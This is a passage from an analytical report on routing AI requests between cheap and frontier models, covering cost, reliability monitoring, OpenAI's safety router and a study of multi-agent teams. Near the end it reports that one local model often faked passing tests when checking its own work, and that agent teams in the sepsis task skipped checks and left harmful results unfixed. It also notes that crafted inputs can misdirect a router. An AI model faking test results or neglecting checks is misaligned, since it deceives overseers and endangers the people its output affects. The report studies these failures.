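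The legal AI company Harvey describes its design but gives no figures. It assigns everyday work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which can call Anthropic's Fable 5 when it classifies a task as too hard. This is cheap to run because nothing else has to check the answer. But a weak model that misreads a contract clause may also fail to flag the clause as difficult.

### Why the savings can't be averaged

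The four figures in the table average 75%, but this average is not meaningful because they measure different things. One is a share of tokens, and the other three are shares of cost, one for a group of tasks, one for a single case and one for a single project. The baselines also differ, and a company that used to send everything to an overpriced model can save more than one that already chose its models carefully.

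Companies also choose which results to publish. A firm that tried a cheaper model, annoyed its customers and switched back has no reason to publicize it, and a router vendor will emphasize its best case. Discounts make bills even harder to interpret. The chief executive of Pylon, a customer-support platform, said that one AI supplier had given it about $1.6 million in free tokens by late July. Credits like these could sharply reduce a company's bill without any change in the models it uses.

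A survey can catch the failures that press accounts miss. In October, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the software around it. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported that 47% said yes. The remaining figures are shares of that 47%:

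| Result of the swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Needed a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model | 70% |
| Needed more than a month | 36% |
| Needed almost no effort | 13% |
| New model did as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Performance dropped and the company reworked the software, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

About a fifth of all respondents to VentureBeat's survey worked at a company where a model swap had gone wrong in the past year. VentureBeat didn't ask why companies had swapped or whether the new model was cheaper, so the results mix upgrades with downgrades and don't give a failure rate for cost-cutting. The survey covers replacing a model inside a finished product, which is harder than routing a new kind of request. But a router in a live product puts several models behind the same software, so the same trouble can arise with each of them.

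Much of the work of switching models arises because engineers fit software to one model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that a new model "just maybe acts differently" with prompts and tools written for the old one. PayPal trained a smaller, faster model on its own examples for a shopping agent, but accuracy didn't improve enough. PayPal later did less of this training, partly because it had to repeat the work with every new model. Upwork, the freelance marketplace, uses small tuned models for repeated, well-defined jobs such as matching freelancers to projects, but Sudhanshu Bist, who runs its platform engineering, said that in a live system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

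The savings from a cheaper model have to be weighed against the cost of switching to it. Suppose a shop moves its support inbox from Sonnet 5.5 to Haiku 5.5, and the work takes one engineer a month, which costs about $16,000 at $100 an hour. At the prices in the first section's table, the shop saves $342 per 100,000 messages, so it recovers the cost after about 4.7 million messages. If a better model arrives in six months and the shop starts again, it needs nearly 800,000 messages a month to break even. Most shops get fewer than that, though a large retailer would reach it.

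Even companies that sell routing don't promise to remove this work. Tetrate has an automatic mode for choosing models, but its technology chief, Varun Talwar, said it was not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Tetrate's customers start with one team and extend the mode only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. That is a proper test, and it would be useful if some customers published their results.

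### Tokens and dollars on OpenRouter

Usage records avoid the bias that arises when companies pick their best stories. The largest public set comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many providers' models that Stripe agreed in August to buy for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter's automatic router chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a low-cost Google model, about a third of the time and GPT-5.5 only about a tenth, according to 潘. Customers set their own preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10, so the split partly reflects their choices. The split also doesn't show whether the cheap model's answers were good enough, and in *LLMRouterBench* the router did worse than a single cheaper model.

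OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from across the platform between December 2025 and November 2026. Over that year, open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from 31% to 78%. ChinaTechNews' *The AI race is shifting from bigger models to cheaper, smarter systems* (2026) reported that Peter Fenton of the investment firm Benchmark had predicted in July that open-weight models could soon handle most AI usage, and they now do on OpenRouter.

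Closed models, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still account for about 74% of customer spending on the platform. If they carry 22% to 27% of the tokens, an average closed-model token costs roughly eight to ten times as much as an open-weight one.

Whether a model is open or closed is only a rough proxy for its price. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are closed but among the cheapest models on sale, and some large open-weight models cost far more than either. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because a developer who signs up for a marketplace of hundreds of models already intends to shop around. This and the five months separating the figures probably explain much of the difference between OpenRouter's numbers and Jain's 95%.

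### How much of the price fall came from cheaper models

From early January to late November, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid fell 84%, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. Moves to cheaper open-weight models account for only 28% of the fall, according to OpenRouter's own breakdown in 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Reuse of cached text accounts for 33%, and a rise in the share of input tokens for another 16%.

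Agents caused most of those last two changes. OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key as agentic or human from seven signals, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly its requests follow each other. In October the average agentic request had 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a human request, and 99% of agentic tokens were input. An average cached input token costs about an eighth as much as an uncached one and a twenty-eighth as much as an output token. Agents' share of all tokens rose from a fifth to 79%, which would have lowered the average price per token even if every customer had kept the same model.

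The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a job. In November, agentic keys made 21% of requests but accounted for 54% of spending, or about four times as much per request as other keys. The label "agentic" describes only how a key behaves, so a person may be closely supervising its work.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

As the price fell 84%, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price. If it is above 1, a price cut increases total spending. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) put the elasticity at 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth quarter through mid-November. In its latest comparison of four-week periods, token use rose 39% and spending hardly changed.

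The high figure overstates the effect of price alone, because OpenRouter was gaining customers and agents were getting good enough to leave running, so use would have grown even at constant prices. The drop to 1.2 may mean that customers had begun to manage their costs with more urgency, as OpenRouter suggested after noticing that weekly spending had lagged behind token use since early October. It may also mean that the cheapest jobs worth automating were running out, at least for the moment.

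A company's cost per task can fall while its total bill rises. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) argues that a cheaper model changes the price of a call but does not limit the number of calls. The Next Web reported that enterprise AI bills had tripled despite the fall in token prices. If a company's tokens became 75% cheaper and its bill tripled, it was using twelve times as many tokens.

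Tinder, the dating app, expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July it was on course for $10 million a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said he didn't want to see another tenfold rise, and Tinder has started sending some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models to slow the growth of its bill. AT&T similarly wants to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat in the coming years, according to Holmes in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open-weight models, aims to raise that to as much as 70%, and expects these cheaper models to absorb most of the growth in its AI work.

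Whether the extra use is worthwhile depends on the work. A company that summarises every customer call because each summary now costs a cent may learn something useful, or it may produce summaries that nobody reads. Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, warned that a company "can spend billions of tokens and do nothing". A routing report that counts only savings per request doesn't show whether the extra use was worthwhile.

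### Why spending on frontier models kept growing

Customers spent much more on frontier models in 2026, which seems odd if most work doesn't need one. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion in January, up 233% in a year, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged over two months. Anthropic showed investors in October that its revenue was still growing fast, though more slowly than before (Patience 2026, *Patience on AI*). Closed models' revenue on OpenRouter grew at least about sixfold between January and late November, even assuming they took all the spending there in January.

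This is weaker evidence against a surplus than it looks. A company that routes perfectly, sending 90% of equal-length requests to a cheap model and 10% to one that costs 25 times as much, spends 74% of its money on the 10%. OpenRouter's split between tokens and dollars follows the same pattern. Frontier revenue would rise if the hard tenth of the work were growing quickly, however well the small models did on the rest.

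There are good reasons to think it was growing. Use of coding agents rose quickly in 2026, and they run long jobs, where the gap between tiers is widest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open and closed models could both do tasks that take a person under eight hours, but only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open models reached each length about four months later. A company that wants the longest jobs done now therefore has to pay for a frontier model, even if it could pay much less by waiting a few months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its finding that they trail is credible.

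Switching costs explain some of the rest, as the VentureBeat survey suggests, and so does caution. AT&T, for example, uses open-weight models from NVIDIA, Meta and Google but not those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose risks it is still evaluating. Caution can also encourage routing. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported that some customers turn to routers because they don't want to share their data with the frontier labs.

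Router vendors prefer to explain the use of expensive models as habit, because a company can fix a habit by buying a router. Wang's account of people writing emails with Opus shows that the habit exists. But OpenRouter's customers have little habit or engineering work stopping them from switching, since they can change models with a line of code, and they still spend nearly three quarters of their money on closed models. They presumably think some of their work needs those models. Habit and the difficulty of switching probably matter more at large companies with older systems. Nobody has published a test that moves a random share of the work to a cheaper tier and grades both sets of answers blind, which would separate these causes from a real need for expensive models.

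Executives' estimates of the surplus also don't show whether smaller models could do the same work. Kuruvila thinks that models such as Astra and Fable are now capable enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, which implies only that Tinder would gain little from a better frontier model on those tasks.

The labs have cut their own prices, partly in response to open-weight competition. Patience argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Speakers at a September conference also credited the labs' cheaper releases with helping to contain costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. Customers who have never used an open-weight model may still be paying less because such models exist. To work out how much its router saved, a company that built one this summer has to subtract the savings from price cuts from the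 fall in its bill.

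## What routing does to reliability checks and human oversight

Most companies that publish their savings from routing give no figure for quality. AT&T reported an average quality decline of 2%, but an average can stay close to its target while one group of users gets almost nothing but wrong answers.

### Failures that an average hides

Elbakoury and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a strong model answers every question correctly and a cheap one answers 99% correctly. A company that wants 99% of the strong model's quality can therefore send every question to the cheap one. But all the cheap model's errors are on questions about how certain medicines interact, and it gets every one of those wrong. A health service that took 100,000 questions a month could meet the 99% target while giving wrong answers to all 1,000 people who asked about those medicines.

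Real errors are rarely this concentrated, but they do cluster. A router trained mostly on English is more likely to misjudge a message in a minority language, and there are too few of these messages for the failures to change the average much. A target set as a percentage of the strong model's score also allows more errors than it seems to. If the strong model is 99% accurate, keeping 95% of that score allows accuracy to fall to 94.05%, which means nearly six times as many errors.

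One remedy is to set a separate minimum for each group, such as each language or topic. In the medicines case, the company would have to send the interaction questions to the strong model. At a price ratio of 25, the bill would still fall about 20-fold, compared with 25-fold if the cheap model answered everything. But somebody has to think of each group beforehand, and a group's average can hide poor results in a smaller group inside it, such as questions about children's doses. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of routing among several models, names its task groups in advance and reports both the quality of the answers and the router's choices for each group. These results show whether cost-cutting has sent one group disproportionately to a weaker model.

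A minimum still allows the cheap model to answer if it scores well enough on the group. If a company wants a particular model to handle a type of request regardless of scores, Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a fixed rule that overrides the router. A router estimates how hard a question is, but a question about a dose can be easy to answer and still very dangerous to get wrong. They add that the company should choose the model by testing candidates on that type of request, because a small model trained for a narrow field sometimes beats a general one that costs far more.

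The rule can also send the request to a person. If a pharmacist spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 questions, that would take 83 hours a month, or about half a full-time job. A rule helps only with the requests it detects. If it detected 95% of the interaction questions, 50 people a month would still get a wrong answer.

Accuracy can also mislead when the router is allowed to decline requests, because declining the hard ones makes the remaining answers more accurate. When Hu and colleagues adopted the cheapest router that passed a company's tests, it later made too many errors in 10.8% of cases, declined too many requests in 16.6%, and did both in 2.2%. A company that tracks only accuracy would miss the most common failure, declining too many requests, and the people turned away may all be asking about the same thing.

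### Quality that declines without an error message

Good results in every group at launch don't guarantee good results a month later. Mane warns that, besides model updates and longer inputs, a change in quantization can quietly lower the cheap tier's quality. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on smaller hardware. Ordinary monitoring software looks for crashes and timeouts, so it doesn't detect slightly worse answers.

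A fault at Anthropic in 2025 shows how long misrouting can go unnoticed, even at a company that builds the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 5 August the company's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. This affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September.

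Two unrelated faults overlapped with the misrouting, which made the complaints look contradictory. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The misrouting was between servers running the same model, and routing between different models gives a company more places where similar faults can occur.

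In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the answers less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful |
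| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The instruction had gone through several weeks of internal testing without a problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

Drops of that size are hard to detect. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of a cheap model's answers and the true rate falls to 87%. A company would need to grade nearly 1,800 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard. If the rate fell to 80%, about 200 from each period would be enough. A small company will therefore probably miss a slow decline, though it will notice a collapse.

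A router can also get worse while every model behind it stays the same. It learned from past requests, and a new product feature may bring in harder ones. If the router is retrained on its own past choices, it may keep avoiding a model that would now do the job well, because the data would include few recent examples of that model succeeding. Over-routing, which sends requests to a more expensive model than they need, is even harder to notice because the answers remain good while costs rise.

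Elbakoury and colleagues found two further failures in a routing system that would not produce an error message for the customer. Under heavy load, 26 of 151 attempts to call a model failed, and a cascade whose last model was unavailable could return an earlier answer that its own check had rejected. The second failure was in a cache that reuses a stored answer when a new question closely resembles an old one. All 22 answers it reused were wrong, because the new questions were near-duplicates of old ones but the underlying figures had changed. The cache should do better on an ordinary inbox.

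### What to record for each tier

For every request, the log should show which model answered, whether the request was escalated, and whether a reviewer accepted the answer unchanged. It should also record the model version, the effort setting and the version of the instructions, because a log that listed only "Opus 4.6" would have looked the same before and after Anthropic lowered the default effort in March.

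Mane recommends tracking the accepted share by tier, and the escalation rate is also useful to track. Both need interpretation, because the same change can have a good or a bad cause.

| Change in a tier's records | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Share accepted unchanged falls | The model got worse, the requests got harder, or the reviewers became stricter |
| Escalation rate rises | The model got worse, the requests got harder, or the check now rejects good answers |
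| Escalation rate falls | The model improved, or the check is letting more mistakes through |
| More requests start at the expensive tier and quality is steady | The router is over-routing |

A company can separate some of these causes by running a fixed set of its own questions through every tier each week. Because the questions don't change, a lasting fall in the score suggests a change in the model or its settings. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because the tests it ran elsewhere had missed the misrouted requests.

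Reviewers most need to sample the answers that the check accepted, because these go straight to the customer, while escalated ones have already gone through a stronger model. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of an automatic check that might confirm that invoice data includes a date, an account number and a total. An answer with the wrong account number would pass. The reviewer therefore has to compare the answer with the original invoice, and the company should calculate the error rate among accepted answers separately from the overall rate.

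If a reviewer reads 300 accepted answers chosen at random and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. But random sampling is a poor way to find clustered errors. In the medicines case, a sample of 300 would contain about three interaction questions, all answered wrongly, and the reviewer would report the 1% error rate the company expected. Reviewing thirty answers from each group of questions would reveal the problem.

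The savings from routing have to cover the cost of reviewing answers. Reviewing 300 answers at two minutes each takes ten hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $300, which cancels the saving from moving about 21,000 support messages from Fable to Haiku. A large retailer would hardly notice the expense, but a shop with 5,000 messages a month is probably better off using one good model and reviewing its answers.

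### Several models to test and one person responsible

Every model that a router can choose needs its own safety testing, and so does every new version. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, both called GPT-5 and released seven weeks apart. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of answers that met the company's standards in difficult test conversations:

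| Subject of the conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI made the tests deliberately hard, so the scores don't describe ordinary conversations, and the clinicians who judged the answers for it agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, a company that approved "GPT-5" in August based on its name would have approved a model quite different from the October one. Anyone checking a router that chooses among four models at two effort settings has to collect eight sets of results like these, and repeat some of them after every update.

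Testing each model separately isn't enough either. The World Economic Forum article on the supplier-invoice system describes an attempt to save money by using a cheaper model to read the documents and keeping the premium model for reasoning. The combination used about 68% more computing per invoice, because the reasoning model first had to clean up messier text. In a chat where the model can change with each message, ten replies, each written by either of two models, can follow 1,024 different sequences, and nobody will test them all.

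Models also differ in what they refuse. A customer may get an answer in the morning and a refusal to the same question in the afternoon because the router sent the question to a different model. If a claimant complains about a wrong letter written by an insurer's AI system, the manager responsible for the letters needs to know whether Haiku or Opus wrote it, and which other letters came from the same model. Without a record of which model wrote each letter, the manager can only stop the whole system or leave it all running.

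### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's handling of distressed users in 2025 is the best-known case of a provider routing conversations for safety without users knowing which model was answering. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whatever model the user had chosen. Its tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to talk out of them. The routing therefore moved users to a slower and presumably more expensive model.

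Users discovered OpenAI's safety router before the company explained it. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) describes one user's tests, which showed that prompts meant for GPT-5 were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Other users had made this public on 27 September, and the next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley explained that the router worked message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

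Users who don't know they have been switched to another model have little reason to ask about it. The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI wasn't open about when and why it rerouted messages, and that the practice felt patronising. The trigger had also widened from "acute distress" in the first announcement to "sensitive and emotional topics" in Turley's statement, and harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona were setting it off. Paying subscribers objected most to losing the model they had picked, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The Decoder reported that some asked what a model menu was for if OpenAI could override it, and wanted a way to switch the router off.

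Some of the false alarms were unavoidable. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in every million. A detector that caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would also flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten of the people it rerouted would not be in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off, and accepting it is defensible because an overcautious reply usually does much less harm than a missed emergency.

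The trade-off doesn't justify switching models without telling users, however. Telling distressed people that a system has flagged them could make things worse, but a small label naming the model under every answer would disclose the switch without singling anyone out. Letting users turn the router off is harder to defend, since the people most attached to a flattering model may be the ones the router was meant to protect.

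In October, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states that these messages would go to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to give helpful answers sooner when people had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. The change was reasonable because OpenAI had by then retrained GPT-5 Instant for such conversations, but the best model for high-stakes requests had changed within weeks. OpenAI estimated that undesired answers on sensitive topics fell by 65% to 80%. It attributed most of the drop to the better model, and its figures don't show how much rerouting contributed.

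OpenAI disclosed more when it routed requests from a stronger model to a weaker one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when its monitors detected suspicious cybersecurity activity in GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, they sent the traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that area. Customers' request logs named the model that answered, and the command-line tool showed a notice. Users could report mistakes, and those who verified their identity could regain access to the stronger model. ChatGPT's users had been given neither a record of the switch nor a way to contest it.

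### What a single routing layer makes easier

If forty teams at a company each call models through their own software, the company has to look for records in forty places, and some teams will have kept none. If every request passes through one routing layer, the company can log every call in the same format, remove account numbers before a request leaves its network and block models its lawyers haven't approved. It can also send private data only to models running on its own machines.

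Data rules can conflict with quality rules. A question about a patient's records may be too hard for the local model, while the data rule forbids sending it to Fable. The routing layer then has to pass the question to a person. A company that hasn't planned for this will probably get a poor answer from the local model instead.

Good records also help a company decide where its people should spend their time. The invoice system described in the World Economic Forum article logs every reasoning step. When it can't resolve an invoice, it drafts a summary and a recommended action for a person to review. At the company in the study, one regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention, while another processes only 67% because of problems such as suppliers with several bank accounts and inconsistent tax treatment. If both divisions received the same number of invoices,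 staff in the second would handle 11 times as many as staff in the first, a difference that a company-wide average would hide.

More automatic checking did not help in that system. A design in which a supervising agent could send work back for another attempt was slower and used more computing than a fixed sequence of agents, and it resolved exactly the same invoices. All 44 test invoices had clearly defined errors, so a second attempt might help more on ambiguous ones, which people also find hardest.

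Human review is most useful on steps that make a claim or do something hard to undo. Mane works on an assistant that helps engineers find faults in live systems, where gathering recent changes is treated as labour and deciding what caused the fault as judgement, and the team reviews the judgement. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to keep audit logs, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and block the action if no reviewer is available.

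Sending every request through one layer also means that one wrong setting affects them all. People can write inputs that make a router choose the wrong model, so a company shouldn't rely on the router alone to protect high-stakes requests.

### Who checks the whole job

When several agents share a job, each may do its own part well while none checks the combined result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had eight coders and a project manager, who split the work into eight parts.

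The instructions called for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It was impossible to do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that met the cost limit could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 of the 100 had sepsis. The researchers wanted to see which goal would be abandoned.

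Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation but still attracts views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour in a team on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

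A team that favours the cost limit isn't disobeying, because the goals conflict and the researchers take the single agent's choice as the standard. Their evidence about what the agents did is more informative. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after they accounted for these three behaviours. On the recommender, the same explanation held up consistently only for Opus 4.7. A Claude model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

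In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back into the range of the single agents. On the recommender, it brought them within a few points of the single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. Review by the project manager didn't reliably close the gap. Neither did having agents review each other's parts, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

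That finding about review suggests a risk in delegation between tiers, where a strong model often checks a cheap model's pieces against a specification. Every agent in these teams was as capable as its reviewer, and the pieces still combined into a worse system. A company that delegates should probably make one agent responsible for running the completed work from start to finish, with the authority to fix what it finds. The strongest model is the natural choice, especially since Mane's local model often faked a passing test when it checked its own work.

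How well this finding carries over to mixed tiers is unknown, because every team in the study ran on a single model. Cheap workers might ignore problems outside their own part more often than strong ones, or a strong lead might make up for them. The software Srinivasan and colleagues released lets each agent run on a different model, so a team of Haiku coders with an Opus safety lead would be easy to test. The finding applies least to plain routing, where one model answers each request and there is no team. Mixing models also adds a risk, since earlier work cited by Srinivasan and colleagues shows that people can combine individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone.
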